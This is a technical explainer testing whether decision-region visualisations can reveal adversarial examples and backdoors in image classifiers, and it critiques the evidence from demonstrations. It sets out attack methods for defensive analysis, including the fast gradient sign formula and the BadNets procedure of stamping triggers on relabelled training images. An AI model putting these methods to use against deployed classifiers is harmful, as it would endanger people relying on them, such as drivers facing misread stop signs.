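# Decision-region visualisations as a test for adversarial examples and backdoors in image classifiers

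## Decision regions, adversarial examples and backdoors

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog", "ship" or "stop sign". It thereby divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each class. A decision-region visualisation is a two-dimensional picture of some of those regions, with one colour per class. Some researchers have proposed using such pictures as a security test. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) offers them as a way to inspect how a network treats outliers, manipulated inputs and corrupted training data. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar pictures as the basis of a detector for sabotaged models. A person could find an attack by looking at these pictures only if attacks leave visible marks on the regions and models that nobody has attacked mostly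 lack such marks.

### Images as points in a space

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Two images that differ only slightly in every pixel are close together in this space.

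Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a classifier as a function f that takes an image, represented as a point x, and returns one of k labels. Most classifiers first compute a class probability for each label, with the k probabilities adding up to 1, and then return the label with the highest one. The hard label is this returned label without the probabilities. The decision region of a class is the set of all points x to which f gives that class. A decision boundary is a surface where the answer changes from one class to another, so the two classes tie for the highest probability on it. Under these definitions, a region need not be compact or even in one piece.

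A decision region also contains meaningless images, because most points in image space look like coloured static to a person and the classifier still assigns them a class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 1,000 images of random noise to a network trained on small colour photographs. For 93.4% of them, the network assigned more than half of its probability to a single class. Nearly half of these mistakes were "frog", and none were "ship".

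The photographs in that experiment came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Research on this subject also often uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

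### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues found them in deep networks by searching for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded with every image they tried. Strangely, the same kind of network copes much better with random noise. On handwritten digits, it still classified about half the images correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but none after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size.

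Goodfellow and colleagues then gave a much quicker recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's learned weights. J is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. On CIFAR-10 images, rescaled so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, an ε of 0.1 made a network misclassify 87.15% of the images and give its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

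Such a small change can have a large effect because images have so many dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the method shifts the total by ε·m·n, because the change to every pixel moves the total in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so if the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift is only about ε·m·√n. With 3,072 dimensions, the method therefore shifts the total about 55 times as far as a typical random change. Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

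Defences against adversarial examples help but don't solve the problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers hardened against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten of these models in its tests, and they keep between 43.21% and 70.69% accuracy under attack.

### Backdoors and other poisoned data

An adversarial example exploits a model as it stands, whereas a backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method. The attacker picks a target class and a trigger, such as a small bright pattern. They copy a random sample of the training images, stamp the trigger on the copies and relabel them as the target class. Then they train the model on the original images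 and the stamped copies together. The model learns the real task from the original images, and learns from the stamped copies that the trigger overrides the rest of the image.

Gu and colleagues built a backdoor into a handwritten-digit classifier, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In every case at least 99.9% of the stamped images received the false label, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For street signs the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the model classified 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, so a buyer who checks such a model on ordinary test images will find nothing wrong. They also stuck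 a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor can have more than one target class. In one of the digit experiments, the trigger made the classifier label each digit as the next one up, and a detector that looks for a single favoured class might miss such a backdoor.

The difference between adversarial examples and backdoors is less sharp than Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest in *Neural Cleanse*. They write that an adversarial change is made to fit one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger works on any image. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that researchers have built universal perturbations, single small changes that mislead an ordinary model on most images. A clean model, one trained without any backdoor, can therefore be vulnerable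 to a change that behaves much like a trigger.

Backdoors are only one use of poisoned data, which is training data that an attacker has added or changed. An attacker can also use it to lower the model's overall accuracy, for instance by mislabelling many training images. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that it usually shows up in standard performance metrics, so a defender rarely needs a decision-region visualisation to notice it.

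In a clean-label attack, which is harder to notice, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, perhaps because somebody else does the labelling. The aim may be to plant a backdoor, reduce accuracy, or make the model fail on a few chosen images without a trigger. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. This is difficult, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), because the ordinary content of the image already accounts for the label, so nothing forces the network to rely on the trigger. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) nevertheless succeeds by altering just 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10's.

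### Three detection tasks

A defender may be asking any of three questions, and a method that helps answer one can be useless for the others. Papers on detection often discuss "attacks" in general without separating these questions.

| Question | Object under test | What the defender usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input adversarial? | One image arriving at a working model | The image and the model's output; the model's owner may also have its weights and training data |
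| Is this training set poisoned? | A collection of labelled images | All the images and labels, and any model trained on them |
| Is this finished model backdoored? | A model from an outside supplier | A few clean images and the model, either with its weights or only as a service that returns probabilities or hard labels |

The last case is the most awkward because the defender has no training data to search and no example of the trigger. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights, because their method needs gradients. Su and colleagues need only hard labels and a small set of clean images that covers all the classes. DeepView requires an intermediate level of access. It needs class probabilities because it measures the distance between two images partly by how much the model's probabilities change on the way from one to the other. In a separate case, an image with a trigger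 arrives at a model already in use. The defender then has to test the input, even though the fault lies in the model.

A detector usually produces a score and flags a case when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The true positive rate is the share of attacked cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 20 of 100 clean ones, the rates are 0.9 and 0.2. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so neither means much without the other.

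AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random attacked case scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reported an AUROC of 0.926 for a detector of adversarial digits. The share of adversarial digits it caught depends on the threshold, so this figure does not mean that it caught 92.6% of them. AUROC also depends on the choice of clean cases. Feinman and colleagues included images with harmless random noise among theirs, which is a harder test than ordinary images alone because a detector that merely flags anything unusual would do badly.

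### What an attack should look like

Using decision-region pictures as a test rests on the hope that adversarial examples and backdoors produce recognisable geometry. An adversarial example should lie in a thin pocket of the wrong class, close to a boundary, which a picture might show as an island, a small area of one class surrounded by another. A backdoor should create a short path from every class to the target class, so a picture might show the target class encroaching on all the others.

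Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability pockets, which random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found, when they followed one image of a digit along the direction given by their method, that the wrong answers occurred in long continuous stretches, "not in fine pockets". One image is weak evidence, and their wider theory assumes that a network's output is roughly linear along the adversarial direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted that assumption, finding that the output bends more along this direction than along random ones. This does not show that wrong answers lie in pockets, however, because an output can bend many times along a line and still favour the same wrong class throughout.

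The disagreement matters because the two accounts predict different pictures. If the adversarial example lies in a pocket, as Schulz and colleagues use the word, the picture would show an island, such as a patch of "car" inside the "ship" region. If the wrong region is broad, the example would lie just across an ordinary border, where nothing looks odd. Schulz and colleagues cite Feinman and colleagues for the idea of a pocket, but the earlier paper uses the word for a hollow in the wrong class's own data, well away from the boundary, which would not appear as an island. Feinman and colleagues also allow for two other positions: far from any real data of the wrong class, or near both the data and the boundary.

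For backdoors, Wang and colleagues put the hope into a formula. Let δ(t) be the smallest change that sends images of every other class into the target class t, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left half is close to true by definition, because if stamping the trigger on any image produces class t, no change larger than the trigger is needed. The right half assumes that no equally small change leads into a clean class. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this assumption rests on an unstated intuition that patches able to fool a clean model are "big" and triggers are "small".

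Whether a trigger is small also depends on how one measures size. Wang and colleagues count pixels, and their GTSRB trigger, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, is tiny by that count. But it can be large in straight-line distance through image space. Turning 16 black pixels white changes 48 values by the full range, a distance of about 6.9, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of only about 1.7. The backdoor's "short" route can therefore be four times as long as a typical adversarial one. Some triggers, such as faint reflections or patterns blended over the whole image, are not small in pixels either.

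Su and colleagues nevertheless suggest that such shortcuts explain their pictures of backdoored models, in which the target class surrounded shrunken areas of the other classes. A dominant class is not enough to show that a model has a backdoor, as the network that classified random noise as frogs shows, so the argument depends on the comparison with clean models. The explanation is also hard to confirm from a flat picture, which shows only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions and may not include the direction in which the trigger moves an image.

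## How the two-dimensional views are drawn

Each method of drawing a two-dimensional view picks a surface in image space and colours each point by the classifier's predicted class. A planar slice uses the flat plane through three images, while a decision map uses a usually curved surface that an algorithm fits to hundreds or thousands of images. The choice of surface determines which inputs appear in the picture and how much its shapes depend on the drawing method as well as on the classifier.

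### Planar slices

Su and colleagues took their slicing method from Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, who used it to compare ordinary networks and were not looking for attacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and treat them as points in image space.
2. Subtract to get two differences, v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁.
3. Divide v₁ by its length. This gives e₁, a direction of length 1.
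4. Remove from v₂ the part that runs along e₁, and divide what remains by its length. This gives e₂, a direction at right angles to e₁.
5. Lay a grid over the plane, and turn each grid point (a, b) into the input x₁ + a·e₁ + b·e₂.
6. Run the classifier on every one of these inputs and colour the grid point by its answer.

Suppose images had only three pixel values, with x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (1, 2, 0) and x₃ = (1, 1, 3). The differences from x₁ are v₁ = (0, 2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 3). Scaling v₁ to length 1 gives e₁ = (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the part of v₂ along e₁, which is (0, 1, 0), leaves (0, 0, 3), and scaling that to length 1 gives e₂ = (0, 0, 1). On the slice, the three images have coordinates (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), and a grid point (a, b) stands for the input (1, a, b).

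The first value is 1 in all three images, so it is 1 everywhere on the slice. If a classifier labelled as "ship" every input whose first value exceeds 1.5, this slice would not show it. Similarly, the single-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues used sits in a corner that is black in ordinary handwritten digits. That pixel stays black everywhere on a slice through three such digits, so no input on the slice carries the trigger. The slice could reveal the backdoor only if planting it had also changed how the model classifies images without the trigger.

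The size of the window also affects what the picture shows. Somepalli and colleagues extend theirs by a tenth beyond the three images. In the toy case, a runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and b from −0.3 to 3.3, and the triangle between the images fills about 35% of the picture. Su and colleagues stretch the window by a factor of 5 to show more of the surroundings, so the triangle fills at most about 2%. Every input inside the triangle is a weighted average of three real images, so its pixel values stay in the normal range, but far outside the triangle they often don't. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if a pixel is 0.2 in x₁ and 0.6 in x₂, going five times as far in the same direction gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.2, which is brighter than white. So when one class surrounds the three images in a wide window, much of its area may consist of inputs that nobody could submit as an ordinary picture. The pattern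 may still help to tell models apart, but it mostly reflects how they extrapolate.

Somepalli and colleagues draw their planes through real images because planes elsewhere show very little. When they shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and drew planes through the shuffled images, they found large, smooth regions with few interesting features. One common type of network classified every point as "bird" on planes through images of random pixels.

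They also proved that something like this must happen in any network whose output varies slowly enough. Let h(x) be the probability that a network gives to one class, and let n be the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the outputs for any two images differ by at most L/√n times the distance between them. Then, for an image of random pixels, h(x) lies within t of its median value with probability at least

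1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With n = 3,072, L = 10 and t = 0.2, this comes to more than 99.98%. But if an attacker can move the output from 0 to 1 by changing every pixel value by 8/255, L must be at least 255/8, or about 32, and the guarantee drops to about 57%. The theorem therefore guarantees much less for networks that are easy to fool, and the pictures are better evidence that regions far from real data are uniform.

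A slice also depends heavily on its three images, so Somepalli and colleagues took measurements over 500 slices, each with 2,500 grid points. They trained networks of the same design more than once and checked how often two of them gave the same answer at the same point. With a standard training method, the answers agreed at about 84% of points for ResNet-18, a widely used design, and at about 75% for a small vision transformer, a newer type of network. Two clean models with the same design and training data can therefore disagree over a sixth or a quarter of a picture.

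They also counted the separate regions on 1,000 slices per model. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the regions broke into many fragments in a ResNet-18 cut to about a sixth of its usual width, but were smoother in wider versions. Even with correct labels, the count peaked at about a ninth of the usual width. A slice involves no inverse projection, so an island on it is a real feature of the classifier, not an artefact of that step. But these counts show that fragments can come from the size of the model or from labelling mistakes, without any attacker.

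### Decision maps

A planar slice shows only three images, whereas a decision map places a whole data set on the plane. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, describe the procedure that the main methods share. For a classifier f that somebody has already trained, it comes down to five steps:

1. **Project.** Place every image x in the data set at a point P(x) on the plane.
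2. **Grid.** Cover the resulting scatterplot with a regular grid of pixels.
3. **Inverse project.** Turn each pixel p into an input P⁻¹(p) with the full number of dimensions.
4. **Classify.** Run the classifier on that input.
5. **Colour.** Give the pixel the colour of the answer, f(P⁻¹(p)).

The third step is the difficult one, because a projection discards information. For example, a projection that drops the last of three numbers puts both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9) at (1, 2), and the original can't be recovered from that point alone. The notation P⁻¹ is a little misleading, since no exact inverse exists. An inverse projection produces a plausible image for each point, usually by learning from images whose positions are known.

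If the guess is wrong, the colour under a photograph may belong to a slightly different image. The plot can then show an island that doesn't exist in the classifier, or hide a real one. Planar slices avoid this problem because the rule x₁ + a·e₁ + b·e₂ assigns exactly one input to each pixel and returns the three chosen images unchanged.

The map also depends on the projection method. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most. t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours, which may distort the distances between groups. Two regions that are side by side on such a map may not touch in image space.

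### DBM and SDBM

Decision Boundary Maps (DBM) fits an inverse to any projection the user picks. Wang, Machado and Telea pair UMAP with NNinv, a neural network that learns to map positions back to images. Each training example for NNinv consists of an image's two coordinates and its pixel values. After training, the network can generate an image from any pair of coordinates, including those in the gaps between existing images. iLAMP, an older alternative to NNinv, interpolates between nearby images.

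Neither step in DBM uses the classifier. A defender can therefore draw a suspect model and a clean model on the same layout, and any difference between the two pictures must come from the models. However, a projection based on pixels alone may arrange the images by something irrelevant. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a map that preserves differences in brightness but loses the properties of the objects.

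Supervised Decision Boundary Maps (SDBM) learns the projection and its inverse together with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. SDBM uses two numbers, which are the image's coordinates on the map. The compressing half of the network is the projection, and the rebuilding half is the inverse.

An ordinary autoencoder minimises only the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. SDBM adds a classification loss, which penalises the network for mislabelling an image. The labels can be the true ones or groups that a clustering algorithm finds in the data.

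Wang, Machado and Telea observe that SDBM appears to give smoother boundaries than DBM, but with a fixed projection. Some of this smoothness may come from the classification loss, which encourages the classes to separate before the classifier under test colours the map. An attacker's false labels could also affect the layout, because training the map's autoencoder on a poisoned data set would push it to group the mislabelled images with the class that the attacker gave them.

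### DeepView

DeepView goes further than SDBM by building the answers of the classifier under test into the layout. Schulz and colleagues begin by measuring how differently the classifier treats two inputs. Let r and s be the lists of class probabilities that it gives to them, and let m = (r + s)/2 be their average. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the lists is

d_JS(r, s) = √( ½·KL(r‖m) + ½·KL(s‖m) ),

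where KL(r‖m) is the sum of r_c·ln(r_c/m_c) over all classes c. It is 0 when the two lists are identical. When the classifier is certain of one class for the first input and certain of another for the second, it reaches its maximum of √(ln 2), or about 0.83.

This measure has two weaknesses. It gives a distance of 0 to any two images with the same class probabilities, so such images would all be drawn at the same point. It also ignores how the classifier labels the inputs between two images. Two photographs of ships might have a region labelled "car" between them, which the measure would miss.

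DeepView deals with both problems by walking from one image to the other. It places equally spaced points z₀, z₁, …, zₙ on the straight line from x to y, with z₀ = x and zₙ = y, and adds up the steps:

d(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ [ (1 − λ)·d_JS(g(zᵢ₋₁), g(zᵢ)) + λ·‖zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ‖ ].

Here g(z) is the list of class probabilities for z, and ‖zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two neighbouring points. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of pixel distance relative to changes in the classifier's output. Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the largest that still left images with the same predicted class close together on the map. This was 0.65 for both their data sets.

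Take two images that are 0.1 apart in pixel distance. With λ = 0.65, the pixel part of the distance is always 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. The rest depends on what the classifier does along the way:

| Between the two images, the class probabilities… | DeepView distance |
|---|---|
| stay the same | 0.065 |
| switch completely from one class to another in a single step | 0.356 |
| shift gradually and completely from one class to another | 0.454 |
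| switch completely to another class and later switch back | 0.648 |

In the second row, the switch adds 0.35 × 0.83, or about 0.29. DeepView can separate an adversarial image from its original, even when they look identical to a person, because it can treat two images with different predicted classes as more than five times as far apart as two equally similar images with the same predicted class. In the last row, both images have the same predicted class, and the extra distance comes entirely from the strip between them.

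The formula approximates the distance between two images by following the straight line between them. The exact distance is the length of the shortest path, which may be curved. A curved path could go round a small strip of "car" that the straight line has to cross, so the formula can overstate the distance between two ships. For a smooth classifier and λ = 0, the exact distance equals 1/√8 times the Fisher metric, an established way to measure changes in probabilities.

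The effect of a given λ also depends on the unit of pixel distance, so λ is hard to interpret without knowing that scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical adversarial change moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.7. A complete switch of class would then raise the DeepView distance only from about 1.1 to 1.4, a much weaker separation than in the table.

DeepView then passes the distances to UMAP, which converts them into link strengths. Seen from image i, the link to image j has the strength

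exp( −(d² − ρᵢ)/σᵢ ),

where d is the distance between the two images, ρᵢ is the squared distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ adjusts for how crowded the surroundings of i are. Because the formula squares the distances, an abrupt switch of class in the example above counts about 30 times as much as no switch. Each link gets one strength from either end, say s and t, and UMAP merges them into s + t − st. It then moves the points around the plane until pairs with strong links lie close together and pairs with weak links lie far apart.

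An image's nearest neighbour always gets the full strength of 1, however far away it is, and this affects where an adversarial example is placed. Suppose the classifier classifies an altered ship as a car, and the altered image's DeepView distance to the original ship is 0.356. If the data set has a real car at a pixel distance of 0.5, and the classifier predicts "car" with the same probabilities all along the line between them, their DeepView distance is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The car is then nearer than the original ship, so UMAP is likely to pull the altered ship towards the cars, where it looks normal. If the nearest car is instead at a pixel distance of 0.6, its DeepView distance is 0.39, so the original ship is nearer. The altered image will then tend to stay among the ships and may appear as an island. This is a simplification, because UMAP uses many neighbours, but it shows that the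 same adversarial example could produce an island in one map and none in another, depending on λ and the other images in the set.

To colour the gaps between images, DeepView needs an inverse projection. It uses a weighted average:

P⁻¹(p) = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ)·θᵢ / Σⱼ (wⱼ/σⱼ), with wᵢ = 1/(1 + a·Dᵢ²).

Each θᵢ is a learned point with as many values as an image, and Dᵢ is the distance on the plane from pixel p to θᵢ's position. The method fits these points so that the image reconstructed from each projected position is as close to the original as possible. Suppose there are only two learned points, with a = 1 and equal values of σ, and that a pixel is 0.5 from the first position and 2 from the second. The weights are then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the pixel represents 0.8·θ₁ + 0.2·θ₂.

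Much of a DeepView picture therefore shows how the classifier responds to blends. The setting *a* controls how many images contribute noticeably to each blend. A small value makes the weights fall off slowly with distance, so neighbouring pixels receive similar inputs and the regions tend to look smoother. Schulz and colleagues chose the smallest value that did not greatly reduce the map's accuracy at the known images, so some of the smoothness in their pictures comes from this choice.

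An adversarial example can appear on such a map because it has its own learned point, which allows the inverse to reproduce its tiny changes. If a defender leaves it out, the map blends only the remaining images, which are unlikely to recreate those changes by chance. DeepView is therefore better suited to examining an image that somebody already suspects than to finding unknown adversarial examples. Even then, an island can have causes other than an attack. In the toy example that Schulz and colleagues use to introduce the method, an orange island appears without any attack because the classifier has overfitted to a single orange training point.

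The method is also slow because it computes the distance between every pair of images. For 600 images, computing all 179,700 distances took about 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. Doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the work.

### Extra layers for checking a map

A plain decision map does not show where its colours are unreliable. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) adds five layers that a user can view separately or on top of the map. "Differentiable" refers to the gradients that most of the layers use.

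| Layer | What it measures at pixel p | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the decision boundary | The smallest change to P⁻¹(p) that gives it another class | Inputs that look safe on the map but lie close to a boundary in image space |
| Distance to the training data | How far P⁻¹(p) is from the nearest training image | Areas where the classifier is extrapolating |
| Space expansion | How far P⁻¹(p) moves when p moves slightly | Neighbouring pixels that stand for very different inputs |
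| Sensitivity to mislabelled samples | How steeply the score for a chosen class changes around P⁻¹(p) | Areas where a few wrong labels could alter the classifier after retraining |
| Class variability | How fast the classifier's scores change as p moves | Differences inside a region of a single colour |

The distance to the boundary is the most relevant layer for adversarial examples. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Machado and colleagues estimate it with DeepFool, a method for generating adversarial examples. The size of the change DeepFool finds is an upper bound on the true distance. Their program attacks all 90,000 inputs in a map of 300 by 300 pixels in less than a second.

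The layers were tried on a classifier of handwritten digits, with the map drawn using t-SNE and NNinv. The classifier gave its answers a probability close to 1 almost everywhere except in narrow bands along the boundaries. But the distance to the nearest boundary in image space varied greatly within regions, and some whole regions lay close to a boundary. A high probability and a pixel's distance from the nearest border on the map were therefore both poor guides to the distance in image space.

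Machado and colleagues offer two measures of distance to the training data. One is the distance to the nearest training image of any class, and the other is the distance to the nearest training image with the label that the classifier gives to P⁻¹(p). On the digit map, the second measure showed that an area on the border between "2" and "6" was far from any training image with the assigned label, which was not apparent from the classifier's confidence.

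These layers could help a defender interpret an island. If the island is far from all training data, it may affect only inputs that never occur in practice. If the space expansion is high, the island may not be close to its surroundings in image space, in which case it is not a pocket. An island that passes both checks is more likely to be a real feature of the classifier. But the layers cannot show whether an attacker put it there, because clean models also have boundaries close to ordinary images. The layers also require gradients from both the classifier and the inverse projection, so a defender who receives only hard labels cannot use them.

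### Newer inverse projections

Researchers have recently tried to make the inverse step easier to understand or more flexible. In *MultiInv*, Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the learned inverse with multilateration, the geometrical principle that lets a receiver find its position from its distances to several known places. They assume that distances on the plane equal distances between the original data points. To invert a pixel, they measure its distance from several projected data points, then look for the input that is the same distances from the original points.

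In two dimensions, the distances to three reference points are enough to locate an unknown point. For example, if the squared distances from (u, v) to (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) are 5, 13 and 2, then u² + v² = 5, (u − 4)² + v² = 13 and u² + (v − 3)² = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the other two removes the squares and leaves −8u + 16 = 8 and −6v + 9 = −3, so the point is (1, 2). In n dimensions, the same method needs n + 1 reference points and produces n linear equations.

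A colour image from CIFAR-10 would therefore require 3,073 reference images and a system of 3,072 equations for every pixel of the map. A defender with only a few clean images could not use the method. The assumption about distances is also hard to satisfy for complex data, since a two-dimensional projection can rarely preserve them. Blumberg and colleagues tested six data sets with at most 63 dimensions, none of them images. On the largest, using a projection designed to preserve distances, their reconstructions had an average error above 7, compared with less than 0.07 for three older inverses.

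One of their failed attempts shows that a drawing method can produce a false sign of a backdoor. They tried several rules for selecting the reference points, including one that always takes the points whose distances the projection preserves best. On a synthetic data set with five clusters, this rule picked one point from a cluster in the corner and all the others from a second cluster. The resulting map was perfectly smooth, but the corner cluster's class covered most of it, even places that were closer to other classes. The choice of reference points caused this in a classifier that had no planted backdoor. Random selection, repeated many times, avoided the problem but gave more jagged boundaries.

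All the decision maps described so far show one fixed surface in image space, so they miss anything the classifier does elsewhere. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. The name stands for "loss-controlled inverse projection", where "loss" means the information that the projection discards. The method is designed to recover this information and store it separately.

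The method uses three neural networks. An encoder turns each image into a code of 16 numbers. A decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code and the image's two coordinates on the map. The third network is trained to predict the coordinates from the code alone, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail, so the code should contain only information that the coordinates don't provide. For handwritten digits, the position on the map mostly determined which digit appeared, and the code determined the handwriting style.

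For a pixel without an image, the method interpolates a code from the known images. The user can then choose a source, which is a point p₀ on the map, and a target, which is an image from the data set. If Δ is the target's code minus the source's code, the code at each pixel p changes by

α·exp( −‖p − p₀‖²/(2σ²) )·Δ.

A slider sets α. At α = 0 the surface keeps its original position, and at α = 1 the code at the source becomes the target's code. Negative values push the surface in the opposite direction. The setting σ, unrelated to the σᵢ in UMAP, controls how far the effect spreads. The pull has 61% of its full strength at a distance of σ from the source, and about 1% at 3σ.

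Wang, Dennig and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier for synthetic three-dimensional data with six classes. They moved the surface with α = 0.9 and α = −0.8, and the decision map changed each time although the classifier did not. A defender could use the slider to explore the surroundings of a suspicious image in several directions. But the slider also allows many more pictures, and somebody who tries enough of them may well find an island in a clean model. The decoder also has to rebuild each image from 18 numbers, so it is unlikely to reproduce adversarial noise spread faintly over thousands of pixel values.

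## Demonstrations on single models and images

Much of the evidence for spotting attacks by eye comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a single model or image themselves, plot the decision regions and point out the attack. A demonstration can show that an attack is sometimes visible, but not how often a clean model looks just as suspicious. To measure that, researchers would need plots of clean models, a count of false alarms and a viewer who doesn't know where the attack is. A demonstration may also rely on plotting attacked images, which a defender who has just received a finished model doesn't have.

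### Church window plots

A church window plot is a planar slice through a single image along directions the author chooses. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) explains that the plots are named for their resemblance to stained glass. In David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow's plots, the original image is in the middle, the horizontal axis follows a known adversarial direction, and the vertical axis is perpendicular to it.

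In his Berkeley lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed such maps together with maps along random directions. The lesson on his slide of random maps was "Adversarial examples are not noise". *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) makes a similar comparison with four planes centred on an original image. The planes share a horizontal axis, and the vertical axis is either random noise or a direction found by one of three attacks. The boundary is far from the image along the random direction and close to it along each attack direction.

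This contrast has the same cause as the weakness of random noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the adversarial one. If the space has n dimensions and the nearest boundary is flat, the boundary is typically about √(n/2) times as far away on a plane through two random directions as it is along the adversarial direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 39, so a boundary 0.12 away along the adversarial direction would appear about 4.7 away in a random slice, and a smaller window would show a single colour.

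A church window plot shows the attack because whoever draws it uses the attack to choose the plane. A defender who already has the adversarial direction doesn't need the plot to find it. With only the model's weights, a defender can compute a gradient for any image and use it as an axis, but clean models also have decision boundaries close to the image in that direction.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) shows this for larger networks. It uses one photograph of an anemone fish from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. One axis of the plane is the gradient direction of VGG-16, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. The paper colours the plane by the predictions of each of five ordinary networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three sizes of ResNet). All five gave the correct answer only in a central area, which was narrower along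 the gradient than along the random direction. This was true even on the side where the gradient at first makes the correct answer more probable, apparently because the gradient changes direction over longer distances.

Unlike the other four networks, VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region. According to the paper, such a hole may help explain why some slightly altered images fool one network but not another. Nobody had sabotaged this network, so a defender cannot treat an island like this as proof of a backdoor. The plane also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 classes for any one network, so an attack aimed at one of the missing classes would not have shown up on it.

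Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) come closest to providing a control for church windows in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They drew planes through three points: a correctly classified image, an adversarial version of it, and a version misclassified because of random noise. In the two planes they discuss most closely, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the adversarial error and the noise error lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. The adversarial error was closer to the original image but otherwise looked no different from the rest of that region.

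Ford and colleagues explain the closeness with a formula for a flat boundary. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, but for most of the images that Ford and colleagues measured, the nearest error they could find was close to the predicted distance. We should therefore expect any classifier that makes occasional mistakes in noise to have a boundary very near an image, so finding one is not evidence that somebody has tampered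 with the model.

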